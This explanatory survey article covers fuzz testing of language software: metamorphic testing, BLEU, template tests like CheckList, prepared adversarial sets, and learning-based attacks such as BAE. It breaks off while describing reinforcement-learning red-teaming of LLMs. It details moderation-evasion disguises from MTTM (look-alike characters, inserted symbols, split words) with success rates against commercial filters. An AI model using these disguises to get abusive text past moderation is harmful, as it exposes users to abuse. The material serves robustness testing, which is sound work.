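# Generation-based, learning-based and mutation-based fuzzers for testing the robustness of language software

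## What fuzzing is and how it came to be used on language software

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, is a way of testing software in which one program (the fuzzer) automatically generates many inputs, feeds them to another program (the target) and records the failures. Engineers use it mainly to find security holes in browsers, operating systems and file readers before attackers do. Since about 2018, researchers have also applied it to machine-learning systems, including language software, which classifies, translates or writes text. These programs now often use a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Language software rarely crashes on an odd input, but testers worry that a small, harmless change of wording will make its answer wrong.

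The term "fuzzing" comes from Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin, who in 1988 assigned a class project that involved feeding random characters to UNIX command-line programs. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) reports that in the 1990 results, about one third of the programs crashed or hung. Miller's fuzzer had no information about how the programs worked and didn't need any, because a crash is a failure whatever the input. The original tools are still in use. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) used a version updated for modern C to test utility programs on eight sets of random input, from under 1 KB up to 100 MB. Even with this simple method, the researchers had to judge some results by hand, because a program that seems to hang may only be waiting for more input or still processing a very large file.

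### The fuzzing loop

To test a software library that reads PNG images, a tester can give a fuzzer a valid image, called the seed. The fuzzer flips a few bytes or deletes a block, then runs the library on the damaged file. The rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure is called the oracle. The oracle here is very simple, counting a crash or a hang as a failure and anything else as a pass. Many modern fuzzers also use feedback. They record which parts of the library's code each file exercised, keep the files that reached new code, and alter those files in the next round. A fuzzer can also work without seeds, building each file from a written description of the PNG format, while the running, judging and feedback stay the same.

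A fuzzer can test a translation program in much the same way as the library. The seed is a German contract clause with an instruction to translate it into English. The fuzzer replaces a word with a near-synonym, submits the text and gets an English sentence back. Nothing crashes, so the oracle has to check the sentence itself. *BASFuzz* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a fuzzer for LLM-based language software, gives an example involving the difference between "unter Bedingungen" (under conditions) and "in Fällen" (in cases). After a slight rewording, a clause that permitted a party to terminate the contract was translated as one that obliged it to. A fuzzer that uses feedback measures how far each English output has drifted from a reference translation and continues from the German variants that caused the most drift.

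The two examples differ in what the fuzzer may do to the seed. An image library should handle any input without crashing, so the fuzzer can alter the file in any way. With a translator, if altering the German sentence changes its meaning, the translation should change too, and a fuzzer that reports this as a bug has raised a false alarm. Miller did not have this problem, but it recurs throughout language fuzzing.

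Language fuzzers are mostly black-box tests, which use only the target's inputs and outputs. White-box testing also uses the internals, which for a neural network are its weights and gradients (gradients show how a small change in the input would change the output). Grey-box testing lies between the two, as in the PNG example, where the fuzzer records which code has been run. Xiao and colleagues give two reasons for black-box testing: companies usually sell LLMs as a service that hides the internals, and even an open model is so large that reading its internals during a test is impractical. The second reason seems weaker, because they ran their own experiments on open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and computing gradients is routine at the small end of that range. Still, a tester who wants one method for every product has little choice other than black-box testing.

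### Judging an output without an answer key

Most sentences that a fuzzer produces have no recorded correct answer. Software testers call this the oracle problem, and they usually get around it with metamorphic testing. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) describes the procedure. The tester applies a fixed rule to an input, runs the target on both versions, and checks whether the two outputs stand in the expected relation, called a metamorphic relation. For example, replacing *film* with *movie* in a review should not change its sentiment label. If the label changes, the tester can tell that at least one of the two answers is wrong without knowing whether the review is favourable.

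*MTTM* (Wang et al., 2023) applied the idea to content moderation software, which filters abusive posts. Its rules disguise a toxic text in ways that should leave it toxic, so the software should still flag it. The highest error-finding rates were 83.9% for Google's commercial product, 51% for Baidu's, 82.5% for Huawei's and 91.2% for moderation algorithms from academic research. These rates depend on the disguised texts still being toxic to a human reader, which the method assumes and cannot check.

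Moderation and sentiment analysis assign labels from a short, fixed list, so two outputs can be compared by checking whether they are identical. That check does not work for translation, dialogue and summarising, which produce open text. Two competent translators will render the same clause differently, and so may one LLM after a harmless change in the source. Xiao and colleagues report that fuzzers designed for label tasks lost between 14% and 85% of their effectiveness when moved to open text, which they attribute to the fuzzers' inability to cope with an open output space. Some of the loss may equally come from the change in how failures are measured, since a drop in a similarity score is not equivalent to a changed label.

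That similarity score is BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", which Papineni and colleagues proposed in 2002 for grading machine translation. BLEU compares an output with a reference translation by counting shared n-grams, an n-gram being a run of n consecutive words:

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log P₁ + w₂ log P₂ + … + w_N log P_N)

P_n, the n-gram precision, is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so an output of "the" repeated six times cannot get a perfect score. The weights w_n are normally all 1/N, which makes the exponential the geometric mean of the precisions. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output length c is greater than the reference length r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. Without it, a translation system could score well by producing only the few words it was most likely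 to get right.

Suppose the reference is "the tenant may terminate the contract", and count only single words and pairs (N = 2):

| Output | P₁ | P₂ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tenant must terminate the contract | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| the tenant can end the contract | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1 | 0.52 |
| the tenant may terminate | 4/4 | 3/3 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

In the top row, five of the six words and three of the five word pairs match, so the score is the square root of 5/6 × 3/5, or 0.71. In the bottom row all the words and pairs match, but the output has only four words to the reference's six, so a penalty of exp(1 − 6/4) reduces the score to 0.61. The sentence that turns a permission into a duty scores highest, and a good paraphrase scores lowest. With the usual setting of N = 4, the two longer outputs score zero because neither shares a run of four words with the reference. BLEU measures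 shared wording, and on a single short sentence a small change in wording can change the score sharply. Xiao and colleagues use BLEU to guide their fuzzer and, with a cut-off of 0.2, to decide what counts as a failure.

### Robustness as a search problem

Informally, a robust program keeps giving acceptable answers when its input varies in ways that ought not to matter. Xiao and colleagues quote a standard definition, the degree to which a system "performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time". That wording has no disturbed input in it and reads more like a definition of reliability. Their mathematical version is more useful. Write I for the original input, F for the target, C(I) for the perturbation space (every altered text that the permitted changes can produce from I), and Δ for a measure of how much an altered text differs from the original, such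 as the share of words replaced. Testing robustness then means solving:

minimise Δ(I, I′) over all I′ in C(I), subject to F(I′) ≠ F(I)

Robustness can be measured by the smallest permitted change to the input that changes the output. Suppose changing one word of a twenty-word input flips one classifier's label, while flipping another's takes four. Their minimums are 5% and 20%, so the second classifier is more robust on that input.

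The condition F(I′) ≠ F(I) asks only for a different output. For a label task that nearly suffices, provided that the label was right to begin with and that C(I) contains only texts with the same meaning. For translation it is far too weak, since almost any rewording produces some difference in the English. The change has to be a change for the worse, and so the formula that Xiao and colleagues actually build their fuzzer on is another one:

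maximise L(F(I + δ), T) over all changes δ that the constraints C allow

Here T is the reference translation and L is a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, in this case minus the BLEU score. With this second formula, the fuzzer looks for the most damage it can cause without exceeding a limit on the amount of change. With the earlier formula, it looks for the least change that causes a required amount of damage, so the two can give different answers. A fuzzer that follows the second formula and stops once BLEU drops below a threshold will return a change that is small enough and harmful enough, but a smaller one might also have worked.

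No practical fuzzer could give that assurance anyway. If each of ten words in a sentence can be kept or replaced with one of ten alternatives, the sentence has 11¹⁰ variants, about 26 billion, and testing each one takes a query, or one call to the target. Fuzzers therefore sample the variants or search them using rules of thumb, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their own search only approximates the optimum. An input that breaks the target shows that the smallest harmful change is no larger than the one made to produce that input, but a search that finds no such input may mean either that the target is robust or that the fuzzer looked in the wrong places.

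### Where the three families come from

Testers of ordinary software have long divided fuzzers into two kinds. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey of the field, distinguishes generation-based fuzzers, which produce inputs from a model of what the target expects, from mutation-based fuzzers, which alter a given seed input. The model is often a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which inputs are well formed. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021) makes the same distinction and explains the trade-off. Mutation is easy to set up because it needs little or no description of the input's structure. A grammar takes far more time and expertise to write, but its inputs pass the target's validity checks and so test the code that runs after them. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) cites an experiment on PNG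 files in which mutation-based fuzzing reached on average only 24% of the code coverage of generation-based fuzzing.

*Fuzz4All* (Xia, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on fuzzing compilers and other programs that take code as input, describes two traditional kinds of fuzzer, generation-based and mutation-based, and learning-based fuzzers that complement them. Generation-based fuzzers write complete pieces of code from a grammar and built-in knowledge of the language. One of them, Csmith, which writes C programs to test C compilers, has more than 80,000 lines of code. Mutation-based fuzzers apply "mutation operators or transformation rules" to good seeds. Most learning-based fuzzers train a neural network to write the inputs. The paper treats the direct use of ready-made LLMs as a further development, so it arguably doesn't divide fuzzers strictly into three kinds.

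Xiao and colleagues apply the strict scheme to language software, citing the earlier work for it. They use "learning-based" in the same sense as before. They use "generation-based" for fuzzers that "create input data offline using predefined mutation rules", where "offline" means before the target has run. They use "mutation-based" for fuzzers that repeat the loop and adjust their alterations according to the target's responses.

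The shift makes some sense. A compiler rejects ill-formed programs, so a grammar helps a fuzzer produce inputs that the compiler will accept. A translator accepts any string of characters, and no grammar of German determines which sentences are fair tests. The closest equivalents to a grammar in language testing are templates with blanks to fill and fixed lists of rewriting rules. But rewriting rules need existing text to work on, so how a tool that uses them is classified depends on the definition. MTTM, which tests moderation software, applies fixed rules to existing toxic texts. Under Xia and colleagues' wording, it is mutation-based because it transforms seeds. Xiao and colleagues classify it as generation-based because its rules are set in advance and the target's answers do not guide them.

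| Tool | What makes the input | Do the target's responses steer the next input? | Family as Xia and colleagues define it | Family as Xiao and colleagues define it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith | a grammar, from scratch | no | generation-based | generation-based |
| MTTM | fixed rules, from a seed | no | mutation-based | generation-based |
| BASFuzz | word substitutions, from a seed | yes | mutation-based | mutation-based |

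An older survey, *A Review of Machine Learning Applications in Fuzzing* (2019), also has three families, but they are mutation-based, generation-based and evolutionary. It calls fuzzers mutation-based if they alter their seeds blindly and evolutionary if they learn from the target's behaviour. By those definitions, BASFuzz would be evolutionary and tools like MTTM would be mutation-based, which is nearly the reverse of how Xiao and colleagues use the term "mutation-based".

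Fuzzers differ in who or what makes the input and in whether the target's responses guide the next one. A person can write the rules in advance or a neural network can produce the text, and either kind of input can be used in a single batch or in a loop with feedback. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) makes a similar distinction for ordinary software, classifying fuzzers by how they make a test case and, independently, by how much information about the target they need. The three family names mix these two properties, since "learning-based" refers only to how the input is made, while "mutation-based", as Xiao and colleagues use it, refers mostly to feedback. The names still work tolerably well for language software with the following definitions, although some tools belong to two families. A generation-based fuzzer makes its inputs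 from rules, templates or grammars that someone wrote beforehand. In a learning-based fuzzer, a neural network writes or chooses the inputs. A mutation-based fuzzer repeatedly alters seeds and uses the target's responses to decide what to alter next.

### How common each approach is

A survey posted as a preprint in August 2026 gives a rough count of studies on fuzzing AI systems. It covers 125 studies, found by searching five scholarly databases for work from January 2015 to February 2026 and following citations in both directions. The earliest four date from 2018, and 29 date from 2025. Mutation-based techniques appear in 63 of the studies, coverage-guided ones (which favour inputs that exercise new parts of the target) in 52, learning-based ones in 30, techniques that use an LLM or prompts in 14, and generation-based ones in 7.

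The labels overlap, so a fuzzer that mutates seeds using coverage as a guide counts twice, and the technique categories add up to 218, or about 1.7 per study. Not all the targets are language software. Of the studies, 59 test trained models of every kind, including image classifiers, 38 test the software libraries that such models run on, and most of the rest test compilers for neural networks or complete systems such as self-driving cars. Assigning the labels also required judgment. When one person checked another's decisions on 208 candidate papers, including which papers belonged in the survey, they agreed on 144. Small differences between categories therefore mean little, but the difference between 63 and 7 is large.

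Testing language software with prepared rules may still be more common than this survey makes it appear. The survey uses "generation-based" to mean building new test objects instead of relying on altered seeds, which is close to how compiler testers use the term but also covers some neural generators. More importantly, it included only studies with an iterative loop, in which the fuzzer makes an input, runs the target, observes the result and uses it to guide further tests. It left out papers that mainly define metamorphic relations and papers that treat an attack on a model purely as an optimisation problem. A file of test sentences prepared once and run in a batch has no such loop, so this rule would exclude many prepared test sets, however widely testers use them. Such sets make up much of what Xiao and colleagues call generation-based.

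## Generation-based fuzzers: rules, templates and prepared test sets

Some generation-based fuzzers fill in the blanks of a template, and others apply fixed rewriting rules to existing texts. Researchers also collect difficult texts once and reuse them as a dataset.

### Templates with blanks

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language software one ability at a time, much as engineers test the separate functions of an ordinary program. The tester draws up a grid in which each row is an ability the task requires, such as knowing the vocabulary, handling negation, recognising names or following the order of events. Each column is a type of test, and the tester fills in the cells that make sense for the task.

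A minimum functionality test is a batch of short, simple texts with known labels. An invariance test changes a text in a way that should leave the output the same, and a directional expectation test changes a text in a way that should move the output in a known direction. Invariance and directional expectation tests use metamorphic relations, so testers can run them on unlabelled texts. The table gives an example of each type of test for Google's commercial sentiment classifier, which Ribeiro and colleagues tested in November 2019.

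| Test type | Ability | Example | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | negation | "I didn't love the food." | any label except negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | names | replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | the label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1 | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | vocabulary | add "You are lame." to a tweet to an airline | the sentiment score rises by more than 0.1 | 34.6% |

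The negation test uses the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}." The tool fills the blanks with every combination of words. With two negations (*didn't*, *can't say I*), two verbs (*love*, *like*) and three things (*food*, *flight*, *service*), it makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences. Lists of 5, 10 and 20 words would make 1,000. Nobody has to label them, because negating a positive verb should make each sentence negative. But all 1,000 have the same structure, so they test one construction thoroughly and reveal little about others.

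The tool can also suggest words for the blanks, using RoBERTa, a neural network that predicts missing words. For "I really … the flight" it proposes *enjoyed*, *liked*, *loved* and *regret*, and the tester sorts these into positive and negative lists.

The commercial products failed on some very simple sentences. When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Microsoft's and Amazon's classifiers failed every test and Google's failed 90.4%. Ribeiro and colleagues chose to print tests with high failure rates, so these figures don't measure error rates in everyday use. The results are also old and don't show how today's products perform.

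A more lasting result is that two classifiers with similar accuracy on ordinary reviews can differ greatly in how well they handle negation. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two research classifiers, one built on BERT and one on RoBERTa, a later network derived from BERT. On film reviews containing a negation, the BERT classifier was right 91.5% of the time and the RoBERTa classifier 93.9%. On the tests with a negation at the end, BERT failed 84.8% and RoBERTa 7.2%. A review usually contains other clues to the writer's opinion, so a classifier can often get the label right without handling the negation.

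The benefit of the templates themselves is less clear. In a user study, 18 practitioners in three groups of six tested a model that recognises duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth fixing. Those with a list of abilities found 5.5, and those with both the list and the templates found 6.2. Adding templates raised the number of sentences per test from 5 to 198, but it raised the number of bugs by less than one, which is well within the variation between participants. The groups are too small for certainty, but the list of abilities seems to account for most of the improvement.

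### Fixed rules applied in bulk

MTTM, which Wang, Lyu and colleagues built to test content moderation software, has eleven rewriting rules. To find out how people evade moderation, three annotators read 2,000 messages from social media, a consumer forum and a shopping site. They judged 1,476 to be toxic, and in 121 of these they thought the writer had disguised the wording on purpose. The researchers turned the disguises into six rules that change characters, four that change words, and one that surrounds the message with harmless sentences. Some of the rules are based on few examples. The one that merges letters, such as writing "m" for "rn", comes from a single message.

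MTTM first submits the unaltered toxic texts and keeps the ones that the software flags as seeds. In each dataset it picks the 20 words that are most typical of toxic text compared with ordinary text. It disguises those words by one of the rules and submits the result. (The rule about harmless sentences needs no target words.) If the software no longer flags the text, MTTM counts an error, and the error finding rate is the number of errors divided by the number of tests. These are some of the rates for abusive language:

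| Rule | Google | Baidu | Huawei | Academic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking characters ("α" for "a") | 19.4% | 28.0% | 75.9% | 91.2% |
| Inserted symbols ("H\*ell\*o") | 57.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 88.9% |
| Split words ("Hell o") | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| Abbreviations | 83.9% | 22.7% | 63.4% | 88.9% |
| Harmless sentences added | 41.7% | 24.7% | 0.0% | 4.6% |

The differences between rules are more useful to a developer than the highest figures. Inserted symbols hardly affected the Baidu and Huawei products. Lyu and colleagues suggest that commercial products clean up text before classifying it, citing a Baidu patent that describes removing unusual characters. The academic model had no such protection but handled added sentences well, whereas these got 41.7% of abusive texts past Google's product.

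The rates leave out toxic texts that the software missed even before MTTM disguised them, and there were many. Baidu's product flagged only 280 of 1,000 spam messages in their original form. Abbreviations then got 52.2% of the tests past it, slightly more than the 51% that the paper's abstract gives as Baidu's highest rate. If a disguise never makes spam easier to catch, the product would stop only about 134 of the 1,000 messages once they were abbreviated. The rates also can't be used to rank the companies, because each product was tested on a different set of seeds, made up of the texts it had flagged.

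Yu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Testing and Improvement of Named Entity Recognition Systems*, applied the same idea to software that finds names in a text and labels them as people, places, organisations and so on. Their tool, TIN, makes three kinds of change:

- It replaces a verb, an adjective or a noun phrase with a similar one and leaves the names alone.
- It turns a statement into a question, so that "Twitter was the obvious solution" becomes "Was Twitter the obvious solution?"
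- It shuffles names of the same type, so that "Spotify, Apple Music, and Deezer" becomes "Apple Music, Spotify, and Deezer".

After a replacement, every name that occurs in both sentences should keep its label. After the other two changes, the software should find the same names with the same labels as before. In one example, TIN replaced "independent" with "American" before "media outlets", and the software changed the label of "BBC News Russian", later in the sentence, from organisation to miscellaneous.

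Yu and colleagues used TIN to test two open models and the commercial services of Microsoft and Amazon on BBC news sentences. They checked 784 of TIN's reports by hand and found a real error in 702 of them, with the share ranging from 85.0% to 93.4% across the four systems. These percentages measure how often TIN's reports were right, not how often the systems mislabel names in the news, so they are not error rates like MTTM's. TIN also cannot detect a mistake that the software makes in the same way in both sentences, but a minimum functionality test can, because the tester has written down the right answer.

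TIN takes some of its replacement words from BERT, so it is partly a learning-based fuzzer, although Xiao and colleagues list it as generation-based.

### Prepared test sets

A prepared test set contains difficult texts with their answers, so that anyone can run the same tests on any model. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) introduced AdvGLUE, which was built by applying 14 kinds of attack to texts from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Crowd workers then checked the altered texts. In another set, ANLI, the model has to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Facebook AI Research built ANLI in three rounds, the third of which is the hardest.

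*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used both sets to compare ChatGPT, then a few months old, with nine other models. Its texts came from existing datasets, except for a 30-sentence translation test made from AdvGLUE. The percentages below are shares of texts that the models got wrong.

| Task | Texts | Random guessing | Best other model | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
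| AdvGLUE: sentiment | 148 | 50.0% | 40.5% | 39.9% |
| AdvGLUE: duplicate questions | 78 | 50.0% | 28.2% | 18.0% |
| AdvGLUE: inference between sentences (MNLI) | 121 | 66.7% | 44.6% | 32.2% |
| AdvGLUE: matching answers to questions | 148 | 50.0% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| AdvGLUE: textual entailment | 81 | 50.0% | 34.6% | 24.7% |
| ANLI, third round | 1,200 | 66.7% | 57.7% | 55.3% |

ChatGPT did best on every task, but on sentiment its lead was a single text out of 148. The samples were small because OpenAI did not yet offer a way to query ChatGPT automatically. A bigger problem is that the table covers only the altered texts. If a model gets 40% of them wrong, some errors may come from the altered wording and others from sentences it would have misread anyway. *DecodingTrust* (2023) dealt with this in its tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by reporting accuracy on the original texts, accuracy on the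 altered ones and the difference. All these models are several generations old, and their scores are of historical interest only.

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents BOSS, which tests robustness mainly with datasets from different sources, not altered versions of the same texts. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), BOSS covers five tasks: sentiment analysis, detecting toxic text, inference between sentences, recognising names, and finding answers in a passage. Each task has one large "in-distribution" dataset, containing the kind of text the model was trained on, and three datasets of a different kind. For sentiment, a tester can train a classifier on Amazon reviews and measure how far its accuracy falls on the other three datasets.

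Yuan and colleagues also evaluated five LLMs. Smaller models trained for the task on enough in-distribution data clearly beat the LLMs on other texts of that kind. On the shifted datasets, LLMs with a few worked examples in their prompts did better. The smaller models had apparently learned patterns that fit their training texts but did not carry over to the shifted datasets.

Because BOSS mostly compares unrelated texts, a fall in accuracy can have several causes. The second dataset may be harder, or its annotators may have drawn the line between neutral and negative differently. The design also requires knowing what the model was trained on, and when an LLM's training data are secret, nobody outside the company can be sure that a dataset is new to it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*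 (2024) explicitly assumes that its shifted test sets lie outside the models' training data.

### What prepared tests are good for

The main advantage of all these methods is that each test comes with its expected result, so a computer can mark the answers by comparing labels, without a reference translation or a similarity score. But the marking is reliable only if the rule gives the right expected result. Two annotators rated a sample of MTTM's disguised texts for toxicity and gave an average score of 4.51 out of 5, so most of the texts had probably stayed toxic, but perhaps not all.

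Runs are also repeatable. A developer can run the same file on last month's and this month's versions of a product and see what has got worse, after allowing for any randomness in the answers. A fuzzer that adapts to the target would probably send the two versions different inputs, which would make the comparison harder.

Each failure comes with a description, so a developer can tell what to fix from a high failure rate on split words or negation, but not from an accuracy of 91%. Microsoft's sentiment team, which already tested its product extensively, found many unknown bugs in a CheckList session of about five hours. To repair a BERT-based abuse detector, Lyu and colleagues added 300 texts that had fooled it to its training data. When they ran MTTM again, the error finding rate for similar-looking characters fell from 71.3% to zero, and no rule had a rate above 5.9%. Accuracy on the ordinary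 test texts fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

### Do fixed sets go stale, and do they leak?

Xiao and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on fixed test sets. Software changes quickly, so an old set may no longer test what matters. If a model's training data includes the set or something like it, the model's score will be too high. They offer these as arguments for their own fuzzer and do not measure either effect.

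A test set is most likely to go stale when its texts were chosen because they fooled a particular model. *DecodingTrust* points out that the attacks behind AdvGLUE were aimed at models similar to BERT. A newer model may have quite different weaknesses, so a good score on AdvGLUE mainly shows that it withstands attacks designed for its predecessors. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* used an expanded version, AdvGLUE++, but that will age too. MTTM's rules can also go out of date, because spammers invent new disguises. Lyu and colleagues list this as a weakness of their work and recommend studying users' messages again when it happens.

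A negation template remains a fair test over time because a sentence like "The food is not poor" will mean the same in ten years. It stops being informative once nearly every model passes it, but it's still worth keeping as a quick check that an update has not broken anything.

Leakage is harder to establish, since the companies that train LLMs rarely publish their data. Wang and colleagues rejected GLUE for one part of their study because ChatGPT's training data might include all of it. Yet AdvGLUE consists of altered GLUE texts, and they used its development set because the test set was not public. ChatGPT may therefore have seen the original sentences with their answers, and possibly the altered ones, which would make its error rates too low. This possibility does not affect their conclusion that ChatGPT was far from perfect, but it weakens their conclusion that ChatGPT was more robust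 than the other models.

Because of concerns about leakage, part of the study used two datasets from 2022, later than the data on which ChatGPT had reportedly been trained. On one of them, a set of product reviews, ChatGPT and DeBERTa-L both scored 60.6 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. DeBERTa-L has 435 million parameters, while ChatGPT reportedly has 175 billion. On the sentiment texts of AdvGLUE, ChatGPT had beaten DeBERTa-L by 27 percentage points. Leakage could explain why that lead disappeared on the product reviews. But the reviews were unaltered, and ChatGPT's advantage may have been in handling altered text.

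Old texts are still in use. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing the safety and security of LLMs, measures robustness partly with 9,592 sentences from *DecodingTrust*. These come from SST-2, the film-review dataset that Ribeiro and colleagues' research classifiers were trained on. Some of the sentences replace words with unusual forms, such as "doth" for "do", and others are paraphrases in a different style. A model that has memorised the reviews and their labels might still recognise them despite the new wording.

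Adaptive fuzzers only partly avoid the problem. Xiao and colleagues' own fuzzer takes its seeds from public datasets such as AG's News, so a model may have been trained on those texts too, though not on the altered versions the fuzzer produces.

### Making new tests from symbolic templates

One way to deal with leaked answers is to keep the template and make new questions from it for every run. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems in words. A symbolic template has variables in place of a problem's names and numbers, conditions that keep the problem sensible, and a formula for the answer. A simple invented one would be:

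> A shop sells {items} at *p* euros each. {Name} buys *n* of them and pays with a *b*-euro note. How much change does {Name} get?
>
> Condition: *n* × *p* < *b*. Answer: *b* − *n* × *p*.

If *p* and *n* are whole numbers from 2 to 9 and *b* is 50 or 100, 118 of the 128 combinations meet the condition. With 20 names and 10 kinds of item, the template makes 23,600 problems. The formula gives the answer to each problem, and a model that has memorised one answer still has to work out the answer to the next problem.

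*GSM-Symbolic* found that models' performance varied significantly between different versions of the same question, and argued that a single score on GSM8K is therefore unreliable. Some of this variation is chance. If a model gets 90% of problems right on average, its scores on successive sets of 100 will vary with a standard deviation of up to 3 percentage points. Only variation beyond that shows that the model is sensitive to names and numbers, and such sensitivity doesn't prove leakage. To show leakage, one would want to see models do consistently better on the published problems than on new versions of equal difficulty.

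A further variant, GSM-NoOp, adds a statement that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the shop problem it might be "Three of the notebooks are smaller than the others". This is an invariance test in CheckList's sense, and performance dropped substantially across the models. The paper concludes that their reasoning may be closer to "sophisticated pattern matching" than to logic. The test doesn't seem able to show that much, because someone who reasons well might assume that every number in a school problem is there to be used, and make the same mistake. The results also apply only to the models of 2024. Newer models have to be tested separately, but the templates make this easy.

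Putting new numbers into a template gives less protection if the model has learned the template itself. MTTM's rules found almost no errors in a small, single-task classifier after it was retrained on 300 examples, which suggests that a model may need few examples to learn a template. A few hundred examples would presumably have much less effect among an LLM's vast training data, but a popular template is likely to have many more published instances than that.

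Regeneration also cannot produce a kind of test that the template's author did not think of. When Microsoft's team used CheckList, they wanted to test whether their product handled hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implied negation, as in "I wish it was good", neither of which Ribeiro and colleagues had thought of. A program could search a template's combinations of negation, verb and thing for the ones that cause the most errors, but none of those combinations would contain a hashtag.

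## Learning-based fuzzers: neural networks that write the tests

Learning-based fuzzers use a neural network to write or choose their test inputs. A network trained on large amounts of text can supply wording that no template's author listed in advance. The designs vary widely. One fuzzer uses a ready-made network to suggest single replacement words, another trains a network until it writes inputs that make a particular target fail, and a third prompts a large language model to write tests. The usual criticisms of learning-based fuzzers (slow training, poor results on new targets, weakness against strong models) don't apply equally to all of these designs.

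### Replacement words from a masked language model

A masked language model is a network trained to fill in missing words. CheckList used one to suggest words to a human tester, who sorted them by hand. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) left out the human and chose between the suggestions using the target's responses. Its targets are text classifiers, and it needs only the probability they return for each label.

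The steps below turn a favourable film review into one that a classifier labels negative. The sentence and the replacements are from the paper, but the probabilities are invented.

1. The classifier gives "This film offers many delights and surprises" a 97% probability of being positive. BAE deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability falls. Suppose it falls most without "film" and next most without "many".
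2. BAE puts a blank in place of "film", and BERT proposes 50 words to fill it.
3. BAE discards any word that is a different part of speech. It also discards any word that changes the sentence too much. To measure this, a second network turns both versions into vectors, and their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) must be at least 0.8.
4. BAE tries the remaining words on the classifier. None of them changes the label, so it keeps the one that lowers the positive probability most. This is "movie", at 80%.
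5. BAE does the same with "many". "This movie offers enough delights and surprises" gets 45%, so the label is now negative, and BAE accepts the sentence as a successful test.

If several words change the label, BAE accepts the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. If the label still hasn't changed after BAE has tried every position, the attempt fails.

The similarity check in step 3 matters because BERT picks words that fit the grammar, even if they change the meaning. In "the food was good", it may suggest replacing "good" with "bad", which would cause a false alarm.

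TextFooler, an earlier fuzzer, takes synonyms from a fixed set of word vectors and uses less context. It turned the same review into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises." When annotators rated naturalness from 1 to 5 on two sets of reviews, the originals averaged 4.26 and 4.35, BAE's replacements 3.91 and 3.89, and TextFooler's 3.17 and 3.41. Annotators also judged sentiment, agreeing with the recorded label for 90% to 96% of the original texts but only 84% to 85% of the BAE texts that fooled the classifier. Perhaps 6 to 10 of every 100 successes were therefore false alarms that passed the similarity check.

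BAE can also insert words. Its most aggressive version replaces a word and then adds another beside it. This cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on Amazon reviews from 96% to 14%. The resulting texts scored higher on an automatic measure of similarity to the originals than texts with replacements alone, but annotators found them less natural and their sentiment harder to recognise. Garg and Ramakrishnan reasonably conclude that the similarity score can't replace human judgment.

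Linyang Li and colleagues published BERT-Attack, which also uses BERT to find replacement words, the same year. Xiao and colleagues class both tools as learning-based. But BAE is just as much a mutation-based fuzzer, because it starts from a seed and uses the target's responses to decide what to alter next. The definition that Xia and colleagues use for compiler fuzzers would also class it as mutation-based. No part of BAE, including BERT, learns during testing.

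### Training a generator by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does change the network. The generator writes a test, the target replies, and a scoring program gives the reply a number, called the reward. Training then adjusts the generator to make high-reward tests more likely. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to look for inputs that draw toxic replies from LLMs. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults.

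Write x for the test, y for the target's reply, π(x) for the probability that the generator writes x, and π₀(x) for the same probability before training. The reward is then:

reward = R(y) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) − λ log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)

- R(y) is the failure score. Here it is the probability, according to a separate classifier, that the reply is toxic.
- The β term keeps the tests fluent. The generator begins as an ordinary language model, which rarely writes gibberish, so moving towards gibberish is expensive. A text that it now writes 100 times as often as before training costs 4.6β, because the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6. The average of the logarithm over the generator's tests is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
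- The λ term, called an entropy bonus, favours randomness. A text that the generator writes half the time earns 0.7λ, and one that it writes 1% of the time earns 4.6λ.
- B₁ rewards new wording. It compares the test with all earlier ones by BLEU and reverses the sign, so a test that shares many word sequences with its predecessors scores low.
- B₂ rewards new meaning in a similar way, using the cosine similarity between sentence vectors.

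The simplest way to train the generator is the policy-gradient update, in which θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers:

θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇ log π(x)

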